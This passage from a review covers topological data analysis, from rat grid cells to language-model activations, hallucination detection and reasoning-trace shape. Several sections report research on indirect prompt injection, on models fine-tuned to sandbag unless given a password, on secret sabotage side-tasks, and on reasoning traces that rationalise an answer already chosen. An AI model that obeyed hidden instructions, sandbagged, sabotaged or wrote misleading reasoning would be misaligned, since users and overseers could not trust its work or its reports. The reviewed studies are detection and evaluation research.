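Persistent homology had its clearest success in neuroscience. In 2022, researchers showed that the joint activity of certain navigation cells in rats has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Studying a language model's activations poses much the same problem, since each moment gives a long list of numbers whose underlying structure can't be seen directly. The rat study and its follow-ups show how much evidence it takes to draw a firm conclusion from a barcode.

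### A torus predicted in advance

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that helps an animal keep track of where it is. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, share the pattern's spacing and orientation, but each cell's pattern has its own offset. As an animal walks along one of the pattern's axes, the module's joint activity therefore returns to the same state at regular intervals. The states along that axis form a circle, and because the activity also repeats in a second direction, the full set of states forms a torus.

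The theory of continuous attractor networks attributes the torus in grid cell activity to the connections between cells. These connections allow only a continuous, low-dimensional family of joint activity patterns, whatever the outside input. In models of grid cells published from 2006 onwards, these patterns lie on a torus, and a single bump of activity moves across it as the animal moves. The models also imply that each cell should keep its place on the torus when the animal changes rooms or falls asleep. Rival feedforward models, in which the pattern comes from the cells' inputs, can also produce a torus, but they don't predict that the arrangement stays fixed.

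Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested these predictions in three rats. A few dozen cells had been enough to reveal a ring of states in head-direction cells, which respond to the direction the head points, but detecting a torus requires many more. The team used Neuropixels probes, which record from hundreds of cells at once, and obtained data from 7,671 cells in four recordings. They found six modules of grid cells. After excluding cells that also responded to head direction, they had between 65 and 149 cells per module for the waking sessions.

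They prepared the data in five steps:

1. They smoothed each cell's spikes over time and sampled all the firing rates every 50 milliseconds, leaving out moments when a waking rat was nearly still. Each sample became a point with one coordinate per cell.
2. They kept the 15,000 samples with the highest average activity.
3. They standardised the rates and kept only the six directions in which the points varied most.
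4. They thinned the points to 1,200 that represented the densest regions.
5. They converted the neighbour relations among these points into distances and computed the barcode.

A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, so its barcode should have one long bar in H0, two in H1 and one in H2, which records cavities. All six modules showed this pattern while the rats searched for food in a square arena.

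As a control, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's record in time by a random amount, which kept each cell's firing pattern but destroyed the timing between cells. They ran 1,000 such shuffles through the same steps, and the four bars were longer than the longest bars from any shuffle. They call the test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established. They also justified using six directions partly by how clearly the two loops stood out, so that setting was not fully independent of the result.

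### The checks beyond the barcode

A barcode does not identify a torus uniquely, because a hollow ball with two separate hoops attached has the same number of pieces, loops and cavities. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two long H1 bars to assign two angles to the activity at each moment, which gave it a position on the supposed torus. The axes met at 60°, as a hexagonal pattern requires, and the vast majority of cells fired around a single place on the surface.

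The rat's movements provided an independent check. The barcode calculation used no information about the rat's location, yet the activity moved smoothly over the torus as the rat moved through the arena. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's actual position did. To avoid circularity, the team took the torus coordinates from a different session and left out the cell whose firing they were predicting.

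The arrangement also persisted in a different environment. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagonal patterns of single cells became distorted, but the four long bars remained. The cells' preferred positions on the torus moved by an average of 31.5° between the arena and the track, compared with 135.8° when the researchers shuffled the cells.

The rat's location no longer drives the cells during sleep, but the torus still appeared in five of six modules in REM sleep and four of six in slow-wave sleep. Cells again kept their places on the torus. One module with only 72 cells showed no torus in either state. Another showed none in slow-wave sleep until the researchers restricted the analysis to the 69 of its 111 cells that fire in bursts. They defined this subset by firing rhythm, not by the torus, but they analyzed it after the full module had shown no torus, so this result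 is weaker than the others.

### How many cells, and what kind of behaviour

In earlier simulations, reported in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (Kang, Xu and Morozov, 2021), about 20 idealised grid cells were enough to find the two loops reliably. With realistic randomness in the spikes, the method needed about 80, and Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings may need substantially more. The method failed when the spacing of the grid pattern exceeded the size of the enclosure, because the animal could not visit the whole repeating tile.

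Two of their results are relevant to language models, where each coordinate of an activation usually mixes many features. Replacing single cells with random mixtures of cells hardly affected the success rate. But when the cells' patterns varied too much from one another, adding cells no longer helped to detect a weak topological signal, because each new cell contributed more irregularity than structure.

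If the torus reflects the network's own connections, as the theory holds, it should appear even when an animal moves in only one dimension. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) tested this in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* by reanalysing recordings of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. They grouped cells by how their firing correlated over time, without using the animal's position. In one mouse, the activity of a group of 211 cells formed a torus both on the wheel and in an open arena, and the cells kept the same positions on it.

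The experimenters again checked the torus against behaviour. In a virtual corridor, they sometimes halved the distance the scene moved for each turn of the wheel, so the mice had to run further to finish a lap. The path across the torus grew longer in 14 of 15 groups of cells, as it should if the cells track the animal's own motion. The paper also reports 17 more toroidal groups from the remaining recordings. These are weaker confirmation, because the team accepted a group only if its cells matched an ideal hexagonal torus.

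### Oscillations and the degree of toroidality

The shuffle test gives only a yes or no. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025), the authors replaced it with a score between 0 and 1 and applied it to the 2022 recordings. They compare a barcode with an idealised version of itself, which keeps the two longest H1 bars, or the single longest H2 bar, and shrinks all the others to the shortest length present. The score in dimension d is

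Γ_d = 1 − d_b(barcode, idealised barcode)

where d_b is the bottleneck distance after rescaling both barcodes. A third loop that lasts almost as long as the first two lowers Γ₁.

Modules that had passed the same shuffle test scored very differently. One scored 0.77 for loops and 0.81 for cavities, while the small module that showed no torus in sleep scored 0.60 and 0.34. Scores also depended on which cells were included. In another module, adding back the cells that respond to head direction reduced the loop score from 0.75 to 0.23.

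Next, di Sarra and colleagues moved every spike by a small random amount. In their main example module, shifts of around 125 milliseconds made little difference. Beyond a critical size, the torus vanished from the barcode, yet the hexagonal maps of the individual cells hardly changed, so regular maps alone are not enough to produce the barcode. The critical size ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds depending on the module, and these values are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about eight cycles per second) and eta (about four).

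The study then simulated 75 cells with hexagonal maps and no connections between them. When the cells shared these rhythms, the barcodes closely resembled the real ones. Without the rhythms, the scores were lower on average and varied widely from run to run. The simulation had no attractor network, so a toroidal barcode alone cannot show that one exists. The main evidence for an attractor is that the arrangement of cells persists across rooms and into sleep.

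The real recordings give weaker support for the role of rhythms. Modules with more eta relative to theta kept their torus under larger shifts, but they also tended to have wider grid spacing, and there were too few modules to separate the two explanations.

The results depended heavily on one preprocessing step, selecting the most active moments. When di Sarra and colleagues used randomly chosen moments instead, toroidality fell drastically in the real data but rose in the simulation without rhythms. Anyone who computes a barcode from a reasoning trace must similarly choose which tokens or sentences to include, usually without a theory of which choice is right.

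### Early work on artificial networks

The best-known early result in artificial networks concerns classifiers. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained networks to separate two classes of points that were tangled together in shapes with known Betti numbers. In a well-trained network, the Betti numbers fell as the points passed through the layers, until each class formed a simple blob. Networks with ReLU activation simplified the data faster than networks with the smooth function tanh, probably because ReLU can merge distinct points by setting every negative value to zero, whereas tanh only stretches and squeezes.

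*Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2019) applies topology to a network's weights. The method builds a graph from the connections between two neighbouring layers, adding them from strongest to weakest, and then combines the lifetimes of the H0 bars into one number. The authors found higher values in networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation, two techniques that improve training, and proposed using the measure to decide when to stop training without a validation set.

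A later paper, *Addressing Caveats of Neural Persistence with Deep Graph Persistence* (2023), found a simpler explanation for much of this. Neural persistence depended mainly on the variance of the weights and on how concentrated the large weights were. In the later layers of deep networks, the large weights had no relevant spatial structure, so the measure was roughly equivalent to the variance. This is a warning for studies of reasoning traces, because a topological measure can correlate with a property of interest and still add nothing to a simple statistic.

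### Language models across layers and during training

The zigzag study by Gardinazzi and colleagues, which follows a cloud of prompts from layer to layer, covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The authors used 16 sets of 500 prompts, linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours, and tracked the loops that formed. They identified four phases:

- In the early layers, many loops form and soon vanish, so the prompts rearrange quickly.
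- Loops born in the middle layers tend to last, so relative positions become stable.
- In the later layers, only small and brief adjustments follow.
- In the last two or three layers, the prompts rearrange again as the model prepares its output.

The authors described these phases after seeing the curves, but they also looked for outside evidence by removing blocks of five neighbouring layers and measuring accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing layers after the middle did little harm, and removing the last few caused another drop. These results agree with the four phases, but they don't show that loops explain the pattern better than a simpler measure of change between layers.

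They also used loop lifetimes to choose which layers to delete, and compared the result with two simpler methods based on the similarity of neighbouring layers, which always chose the same layers. The simpler methods were about as useful overall. Over 11 combinations of model and test, the topological method did better in five, equally well in three and worse in three. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral scored 53.2% with the topological method and 38.2% with the simpler ones, but Llama 2 scored 37.4% with the topological method and 44.0% with the simpler ones.

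Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, tracked activations during fine-tuning in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the topological change happened in the earliest stages of training. The trajectories were distinguishable depending on whether the training data was meant to make a model helpful, harmless or both. Like the zigzag study, this one describes many inputs together rather than a single piece of reasoning.

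### Adversarial inputs

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest topological study of language-model activations. It examines attacks on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The main attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. The researchers also fine-tuned two models to underperform deliberately unless the prompt contained a password.

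Each point in their clouds is the activation at the last token of one prompt. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 attacked prompts, and computed H0 and H1 barcodes. They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers, discarded the highly correlated ones, and trained a logistic regression on the rest. The regression separated clean from attacked samples perfectly at every layer tested in all six models.

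The barcodes of attacked samples generally had longer H0 bars, which means that the points lay further apart, and fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", which is slightly confusing because the points spread out. The H0 result held in all six models. The loop count did not change in a consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and in two of the smaller models one of the loop results reversed at the last layer tested.

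The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because each classification uses 4,096 prompts, which makes even a slight average difference between the classes easy to detect. The samples also overlap heavily, since 64 samples of 4,096 require 262,144 prompts for each class and the whole test set contains only about 62,000. Many of the same prompts therefore almost certainly appeared in both training and test samples.

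By contrast, the baselines in the paper classify single prompts. On Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that separates classes with a flat boundary, reached 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods separate the classes well, and present topology as a way to describe the difference between them. That is a reasonable aim, but linear discriminant analysis already detects attacks almost perfectly from single prompts, which is a harder task.

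A further experiment comes closer to what a study of single traces would need, because it builds a separate cloud of points for each prompt. It plots every neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next, with one point per neuron, and measures the total lifetime of the loops in the cloud. On Mistral 7B, the average for attacked prompts started below the average for clean ones and diverged sharply from it around layer 12. Shuffling the neurons removed the effect, so it depends on which neuron connects to which. The experiment compares averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so it does not show how well the measure would classify a single prompt.

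The team also tested whether behaviour was linked to how evenly the activations around a prompt spread over different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even for attacks that the model obeyed or ignored than for clean prompts, and less even for attacks that it refused. The measure therefore separates refusals from the other cases, but on this evidence it can't be used to tell whether a hidden instruction affected what the model did.

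### Hallucinations and attention graphs

Other studies build graphs from attention to try to detect hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the supplied documents. These studies sometimes call hallucinated answers "unfaithful", meaning unfaithful to the source text. A trace can be faithful to a document and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector called TOHA. For one attention head, a component that computes its own set of attention weights, TOHA treats each token as a node and defines the distance between two tokens as 1 − w, where w is the attention weight between them. It then sets all distances within the prompt to zero and adds up the lifetimes of the H0 bars to get a score called MTop-Div.

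This score provably equals the total length of the minimum spanning forest that attaches the response to the prompt. The forest is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. A link's length is one minus its weight. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first token's strongest link to the prompt has weight 0.6, so its length is 0.4. The second token's link to the first has weight 0.5, and its strongest link to the prompt has weight 0.1. The forest uses the links of length 0.4 and 0.5, for a total of 0.9. If the first token's strongest link to the prompt weakens to 0.05, the total rises to 1.4, because both tokens now connect to the prompt through the second token's link of length 0.9. A high score thus indicates that the response is only loosely tied to the prompt.

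TOHA divides the score by response length and averages it over at most ten heads, which it selects using a small set of labelled examples. Bazarova and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors on two question-answering sets (MS MARCO and CoQA), a reading-comprehension set (SQuAD) and two sets of news summaries. Each entry below gives TOHA's AUROC, then that of the best other detector.

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM and recent news | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
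|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.69 |

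TOHA has the highest score in 12 of the 21 comparisons and ties in three. Its advantage is largest on the older Llama models and mostly disappears on the two newer ones. These figures also favour TOHA somewhat, because the authors limited the detectors that compare several sampled answers to one to five extra samples, to keep the amount of computation similar.

TOHA may work because many of the heads it selects are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. These heads match the current text to an earlier occurrence and help the model repeat what followed. When there is nothing to copy, they tend to attend to the first token instead, and this often happened in hallucinated answers. Averaging the score over the four strongest copying heads, without any labelled examples, still gave an AUROC of 0.89 on CoQA for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

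This mechanism makes the result easier to trust, but it limits what the score could show about reasoning. A trace that works out a new intermediate result must contain text that is not in the prompt, so a high score is not a sign of rationalisation. A rationalised trace that keeps repeating the question, or a hint planted in it, might get a low score.

*HalluZig* looks for loops as well as connections in attention. It averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest links, and uses zigzag persistence to follow loops from one layer to the next. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to recognise hallucinations from three kinds of barcode summary. On human-labelled Wikipedia-style passages, the best of the three reached an AUROC of 0.82 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.72 for LLM-Check, a detector based on simpler attention statistics. On a set of general-knowledge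 questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 of a method that uses eigenvalues from the attention graph.

These main figures come from the best of several random seeds, so they overstate typical performance. The random forest also has an advantage over LLM-Check because it trains on labels, which LLM-Check doesn't need. Performance also depends on how the barcode is represented. On news summaries from Llama-2-7B, a two-dimensional image of the barcode gave 0.73, but the entropy of the bar lengths gave 0.51, about the same as guessing. TOHA's 0.56 for that model comes from the same collection of summaries, but differences in training data and reporting make a direct comparison unreliable.

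Some evidence suggests that the layer-to-layer changes matter. When *HalluZig* computed a separate barcode for each layer instead, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by almost 13 points. Classifiers trained on one model and tested on another also beat LLM-Check, by 3% in one case and 7% when the models were swapped.

### What would count as a comparable result for reasoning

The grid-cell theory predicted a shape that might not have appeared, and researchers could check the barcode against the animals' movements. None of the language-model studies has both a prediction like this and an independent check. Gardinazzi and colleagues come closest to an independent check, since deleting layers tests their account of what each phase does. Fay and colleagues know for certain which prompts contain attacks, but they found the pattern of spreading points and missing loops by inspecting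 the results. TOHA has a plausible mechanism in the copying heads, but it uses no loops and relies on topology mainly to define a sum of attention distances.

*HalluZig* predicted in advance that factual answers would produce loops that last through many layers, and that hallucinated answers would produce many short-lived ones. But a random forest can use any difference between the barcodes, including the opposite of the predicted one, so its accuracy does not confirm the prediction. A better test would compare the loop lifetimes of the two groups directly, with response length held fixed because longer texts have more tokens that can form loops.

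None of these studies derives a specific barcode for rationalised reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues expect such reasoning to follow a differently shaped path, but they don't specify how many clusters or loops it should have. For grid cells, the number of loops followed from the number of directions in which their firing pattern repeats, but reasoning about an arbitrary question has no obvious equivalent.

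Even when a shape is easy to guess, it may not show how the model reached its answer. In the arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, numbers wrap around after 96, so a circle is a natural guess for the activations that represent them. But we would guess a circle whether the model works step by step or skips the middle expression.

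## Studies of the written text alone

Anyone who has a trace can study the shape of its text, even when the developer keeps the model's activations private. Researchers usually split the trace into steps, embed each step with a separate text encoder, and compute a barcode or a graph from the vectors. They then check whether it correlates with good reasoning. The encoder has no access to the model that wrote the trace, so its vectors describe only the text.

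### Barcodes compared with human solutions

Tan and colleagues used this method on 180 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Eight open-weight models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, each wrote a trace for every problem. The researchers judged the traces by comparing them with worked solutions that mathematicians had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving.

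The comparison uses the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to align genetic sequences. It goes through the model's steps and the human steps in order, either pairing two steps, which adds their cosine similarity to a total, or skipping one, which subtracts a fixed penalty. It selects the pairings that give the highest total. The trace's alignment score is the average similarity of the paired steps. Tan and colleagues then fitted linear regressions to predict this score from either their 28 topological features or six graph features, such as diameter and the small-world index. R² is the share of the variation in the score that a regression accounts for, and adjusted R² corrects for the number of features.

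| Features | Mean R², one regression per model | Adjusted | R², all models together | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Graph | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.030 |

The adjustment matters because R² goes up with every added feature, useful or not. The 28 topological features overlap and amount to about 25 independent ones, and 25 columns of random numbers would give an R² of about 0.14 on 180 traces. We would therefore expect noise alone to produce more than half of the 0.236. The fit is even weaker when a single regression covers all eight models, which suggests that the link between shape and alignment varies between models.

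Topological features still beat graph features after adjustment in seven of the eight models, but the comparison put the graph features at a disadvantage. Minegishi and colleagues, who devised the graph features, clustered the steps from all questions together, whereas Tan and colleagues clustered the steps of each trace separately, using up to 200 clusters. In a trace with 200 or fewer distinct steps, every step gets its own cluster, so the graph is a chain with no loops regardless of how the reasoning went.

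A more serious problem is that the outcome and the topological features come from the same embeddings. Suppose the encoder places all sentences full of algebra close together. A trace that is mostly algebra will then have short H0 bars and a high similarity to the human solution, whether or not its steps follow from one another. The alignment score also ignores whether the final answer is right. Since it averages only over paired steps, a trace that leaves out half of the human solution can still score well.

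Tan and colleagues interpret their results to mean that better traces keep a coherent main line, make short and varied checks, and avoid large detours near the end. The effects are small. A change of one standard deviation in the strongest feature is associated with a change of 0.018 in a score that averages 0.427. They also warn that loops and merging clusters "need not correspond to literal detours or merges" in a proof, and advise against treating a barcode as a map of the model's reasoning.

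### What a loop might mean

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* compares three ways of prompting a model. Chain-of-thought prompting produces a single line of steps, tree-of-thought prompting explores several branches, and graph-of-thought prompting also lets branches merge. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed by the average number of loops in its barcodes.

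| Model and test | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, grade-school mathematics | 67.0% / 0.08 | 75.5% / 0.27 | 79.0% / 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, competition mathematics | 47.5% / 0.12 | 61.7% / 0.25 | 65.7% / 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5, competition mathematics | 43.3% / 0.14 | 51.6% / 0.26 | 60.0% / 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, general knowledge | 54.5% / 0.04 | 51.7% / 0.27 | 52.9% / 0.36 |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises with the number of loops, and the authors conclude that richer topology goes with better performance. The plain chain in the last row is a counterexample, with the fewest loops and the highest accuracy.

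The loops also come partly from the analysis itself. Before computing the barcode, the study adds a vector to each step's embedding that encodes the step's place in the chain, tree or graph. The three prompting methods would therefore give different shapes even if the sentences were the same. The study also reports the number of H0 bars as a sign of complexity, but this should equal the number of steps, because every point starts an H0 bar.

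Within each prompting method, accuracy rose with the number of loops, but it also rose with the number of tokens and the running time, and the paper acknowledges that both predicted accuracy better than loops did. When only the path that led to the final answer was analyzed, the correlations changed sign, and traces with more loops and more tokens were less accurate. The paper concludes that good reasoning explores widely and then settles on a simple path. That may be right, but a longer search would produce the same pattern even if topology contributed nothing.

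One of their examples is a six-step plan for a free day, which lists studying, exercising and relaxing as options and ends with a mixture. Its barcode has one loop, which they attribute to weighing the three options against one another. But half of the distance between steps came from the depth and branch they had assigned to each step, so the loop may reflect their own diagram of the plan.

*Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats loops as a good sign. Its method samples several traces for a question, merges equivalent steps into one graph, and routes the final argument through a long-lasting loop, which the paper treats as a cross-check. With GPT-4o-mini, the method averaged 68.0% accuracy over eight tests, compared with 66.9% for the best rival method. Researchers have therefore interpreted loops as detours,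 as exploration and as verification, and the barcode doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

### Holes made of words

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, do not use embeddings, partly because a loop among embedded steps is hard to interpret. They treat words as points and join all the words in each sentence, except common ones. The resulting complex grows with each sentence, so sentence order replaces distance as the scale.

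A short proof about odd squares shows how a loop forms in this construction. One sentence uses "odd" and "square" together, another "square" and "remainder", and a third "odd" and "remainder". Each pair of words has now appeared together, but no sentence has used all three, so the words form a loop around a hole. If the conclusion comes next and uses all three words, it fills the hole, which then has a lifetime of one sentence. Kapulkin and Kershaw add up the lifetimes of all holes and divide by the average total for 200 versions of the text in which the words are scattered at random. A score below 1 means that the text has fewer holes than the random versions, or closes them sooner.

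Their hypothesis is that good reasoning brings its ideas together and so has a low score, and four experiments agree with it:

- In samples of 24 texts per genre, the median was 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for argumentative philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories.
- In 126 of 135 pairs, a mathematics paper by humans scored lower than a matched paper written by OpenAI's models.
- Among 48 open-weight models solving AIME problems, the more capable ones tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.44.
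- A DeepSeek model worked on 26 tasks, with and without instructions to carry out a secret act of sabotage on the side. The average score was higher with sabotage in 19 of the 26.

Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge that vocabulary, editing and writing style could explain much of this. The sabotage runs also involve two tasks, and therefore two sets of words. A model with two honest tasks might score just as high, and the experiment has no such control. A faithful trace could also score high, because openly discussing the sabotage brings in new words. Kapulkin and Kershaw have not yet tested whether the score can identify individual sabotage runs, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

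### Dependency graphs that a language model extracts

None of these methods records which statements in the text serve as reasons for others. To capture these links, researchers have used a language model to read the trace and draw them as a graph. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) turns traces into trees and uses them to predict whether the answer is correct, with average gains of 3.9 to 8.3 percentage points depending on the model. However, each step in a tree can have only one parent, so a tree cannot show a step that combines two earlier results.

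Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, remove this restriction with a method called CoT2Graph. It splits a trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However", and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters with the next step. Llama-3.1-8B then reads each pair of steps and decides how the earlier one contributes to the later one. There are five types of arrow:

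- inference, where the later step follows directly from the earlier one
- background, where the earlier step supplies knowledge or assumptions
- observation, where the later step comments on the earlier one
- meta-reflection, where the later step plans or checks the work
- repetition, where both steps express the same content

The annotator can also answer "none", and it rates the strength of each arrow from 0 to 10. The method merges repeated steps into one node. A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The network receives each step's position and its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, along with the arrows' types and strengths, but none of the text.

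The table shows its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two distilled DeepSeek models and Xiaomi's MiMo wrote the traces.

| Model | Length alone | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo, 7B | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graphs add some predictive information beyond length, but not much. On the smaller DeepSeek model, Banfi and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what the network relied on. When they kept all the arrows but hid their types, accuracy fell to 66.1%, about the same as for length alone. Hiding only the inference type lowered it to 63.0%. The pattern of connections therefore contributes little without the labels, which come from a language model that has processed the problem and the steps. When Llama labels a step as an inference,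 that label is a judgment that the step follows, so the network learns from an assessment of the text's logic even if it never receives the text.

That reader seems fairly reliable. Its labels matched the majority view of two people and a Claude model on 85.3% of 95 sampled pairs. But the sample came from only three traces, and one of the two people co-wrote the paper. The patterns also transfer unevenly between models. A network trained on the smaller DeepSeek model's traces had an average F1 of 62.0% on that model but 50.0% on MiMo, about what guessing would give with two equal classes.

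Banfi and colleagues then examined which steps the network weighted most. In correct traces, these were mostly in the first quarter, where the model plans and divides up the problem. In incorrect traces, they were in the middle, often at steps where the model tried to combine many earlier threads at once. The weights describe what the network uses to make its prediction, and Banfi and colleagues note that they do not show that the overloaded steps caused the errors.

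### Why a well-shaped text can still be a rationalisation

In the triangle example, a model that works out the perimeter and a model that already has the answer can write the same sentences. Identical texts produce the same embeddings, barcodes and extracted graphs, so any detector that uses only the text has an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs.

Rationalised traces might still differ from genuine ones on average, for example by being more one-sided, so the shape of the text could carry some information about faithfulness. Testing this would require faithfulness labels, which none of the studies above used. Those studies predicted similarity to human solutions, correct answers, general capability or the presence of a second task.

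A measure's success at predicting correct answers doesn't show that it detects unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared graphs extracted from the text with what the model's own predictions depended on, and found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, although the two tend to occur together in the expert labels of Shen and colleagues.

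There is also evidence that coherent text often follows a decision instead of leading to it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. In the most common mismatch, the model had internally committed to an answer before its text reached one, but kept writing plausible steps. Barez and colleagues distinguish failures that a reader can find, because the steps contradict one another, from failures that can be found only with access to the model's internals, because the text is consistent. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that rely on the written rationale, and Wang and colleagues report that a classifier using internal features achieved a 28.4% gain over language-model judges.

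*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) evaluates an extracted graph as an output, without mistaking it for the model's hidden process. This distinction would matter even more if developers trained models on these measures. Tan and colleagues suggest using their features as a signal for reinforcement learning, but this would reward text with those features regardless of the computation that produced it.

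### Finding repetition and gaps

The shape of a text is more useful for finding faults in the text itself. A version of Banfi and colleagues' network that classifies single steps recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps, but also flagged 34.8% of the relevant ones. It recognised only 7.9% of the steps that contained a definite error, such as a miscalculation. This makes sense because redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, whereas a step with a wrong sum can still have a normal position in the graph.

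However, some of their figures for wasted steps are hard to believe. On average, they count 49.0% of steps as inefficient and another 6.6% as repetition that may serve as checking. For the longest third of the smaller DeepSeek model's traces, the two shares add up to 98.9%, which would mean that only about one step in a hundred would have been needed. GPT-5 Mini labeled the steps and probably marked too many as redundant.

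Abandoned attempts are another fault that a graph can record. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a language model to mark each node as successful or failed, and defines the Failed-Step Fraction as the share of nodes that failed. A reader can check the particular passages marked as failed, whereas a loop in a barcode doesn't identify particular passages.

Graph scores can also help choose between several attempts. Banfi and colleagues sampled five traces per question from a broad knowledge test, and the traces were correct 43.2% of the time on average. Choosing the trace with the best graph score raised accuracy to 54.5%, compared with 50.8% for a reward model that read the text. Adding the model's uncertainty about its own tokens raised accuracy to 56.1%.

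Gaps are harder to detect than repetition. Banfi and colleagues report that steps with errors were about 7% more likely to appear before something they depend on, and interpret this as skipped reasoning. But every arrow in their graphs initially runs from an earlier step to a later one, and only merging repeated steps can reverse it, so their measure of skipping may be another measure of repetition. A more direct check would look for a conclusion with no route back to the premises. Even then, a missing step could mean that the model guessed, or that it worked the step out without writing it down.

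## Studies of activation paths: correctness, difficulty and length

Researchers who can record a model's activations can study its computation as well as its text, and a rationalised trace ought to differ from genuine reasoning in that computation. Most studies of activation paths, however, try to predict whether an answer is right or how hard a question is, rather than whether the trace is faithful. They still help to show whether a path's shape adds information beyond a single activation or a word count.

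These studies use "path" in three senses. A path across tokens has one point per recorded token, so it may have thousands. A path across steps keeps one activation per written step, or about five points for a school mathematics problem. A path across layers has one point per layer, however long the text is. Longer traces therefore have longer paths across tokens and steps, and length affects nearly every measure of shape.

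### Right and wrong solutions diverge late

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied activation paths across reasoning steps in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, an instruction-tuned one, and one distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model. The models solved grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with instructions to label their steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They recorded the activation just before each label and just before the marker that introduces the final answer.

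Each step number had its own region of activation space. A linear classifier identified the activations before Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and those before Step 5 with over 90% accuracy in the deeper layers. The Step 1 result is less impressive because that activation comes at the end of the prompt, where the wording is the same for every problem. The model must also represent the next step number to write it. But the regions do not come only from the labels, since the same classifiers reached at least 84% accuracy at their best layer on solutions the model wrote without "Step" labels.

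The distances between successive activations differ between right and wrong solutions, but only near the end. These are averages for the instruction-tuned model's final layer:

| Movement | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.11 | 169.83 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.91 | 75.65 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.01 | 101.62 |

Solutions that end in a wrong answer begin like the others, but their activations move about 12% less just before the answer. *From Stories to Features* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It tracks features related to uncertainty in Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Right and wrong traces started at similar levels, but the right ones shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the wrong ones stayed uncertain. This may account for the difference in movement, because paths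 that end in different places often differ in length too.

### What the path adds to its endpoint

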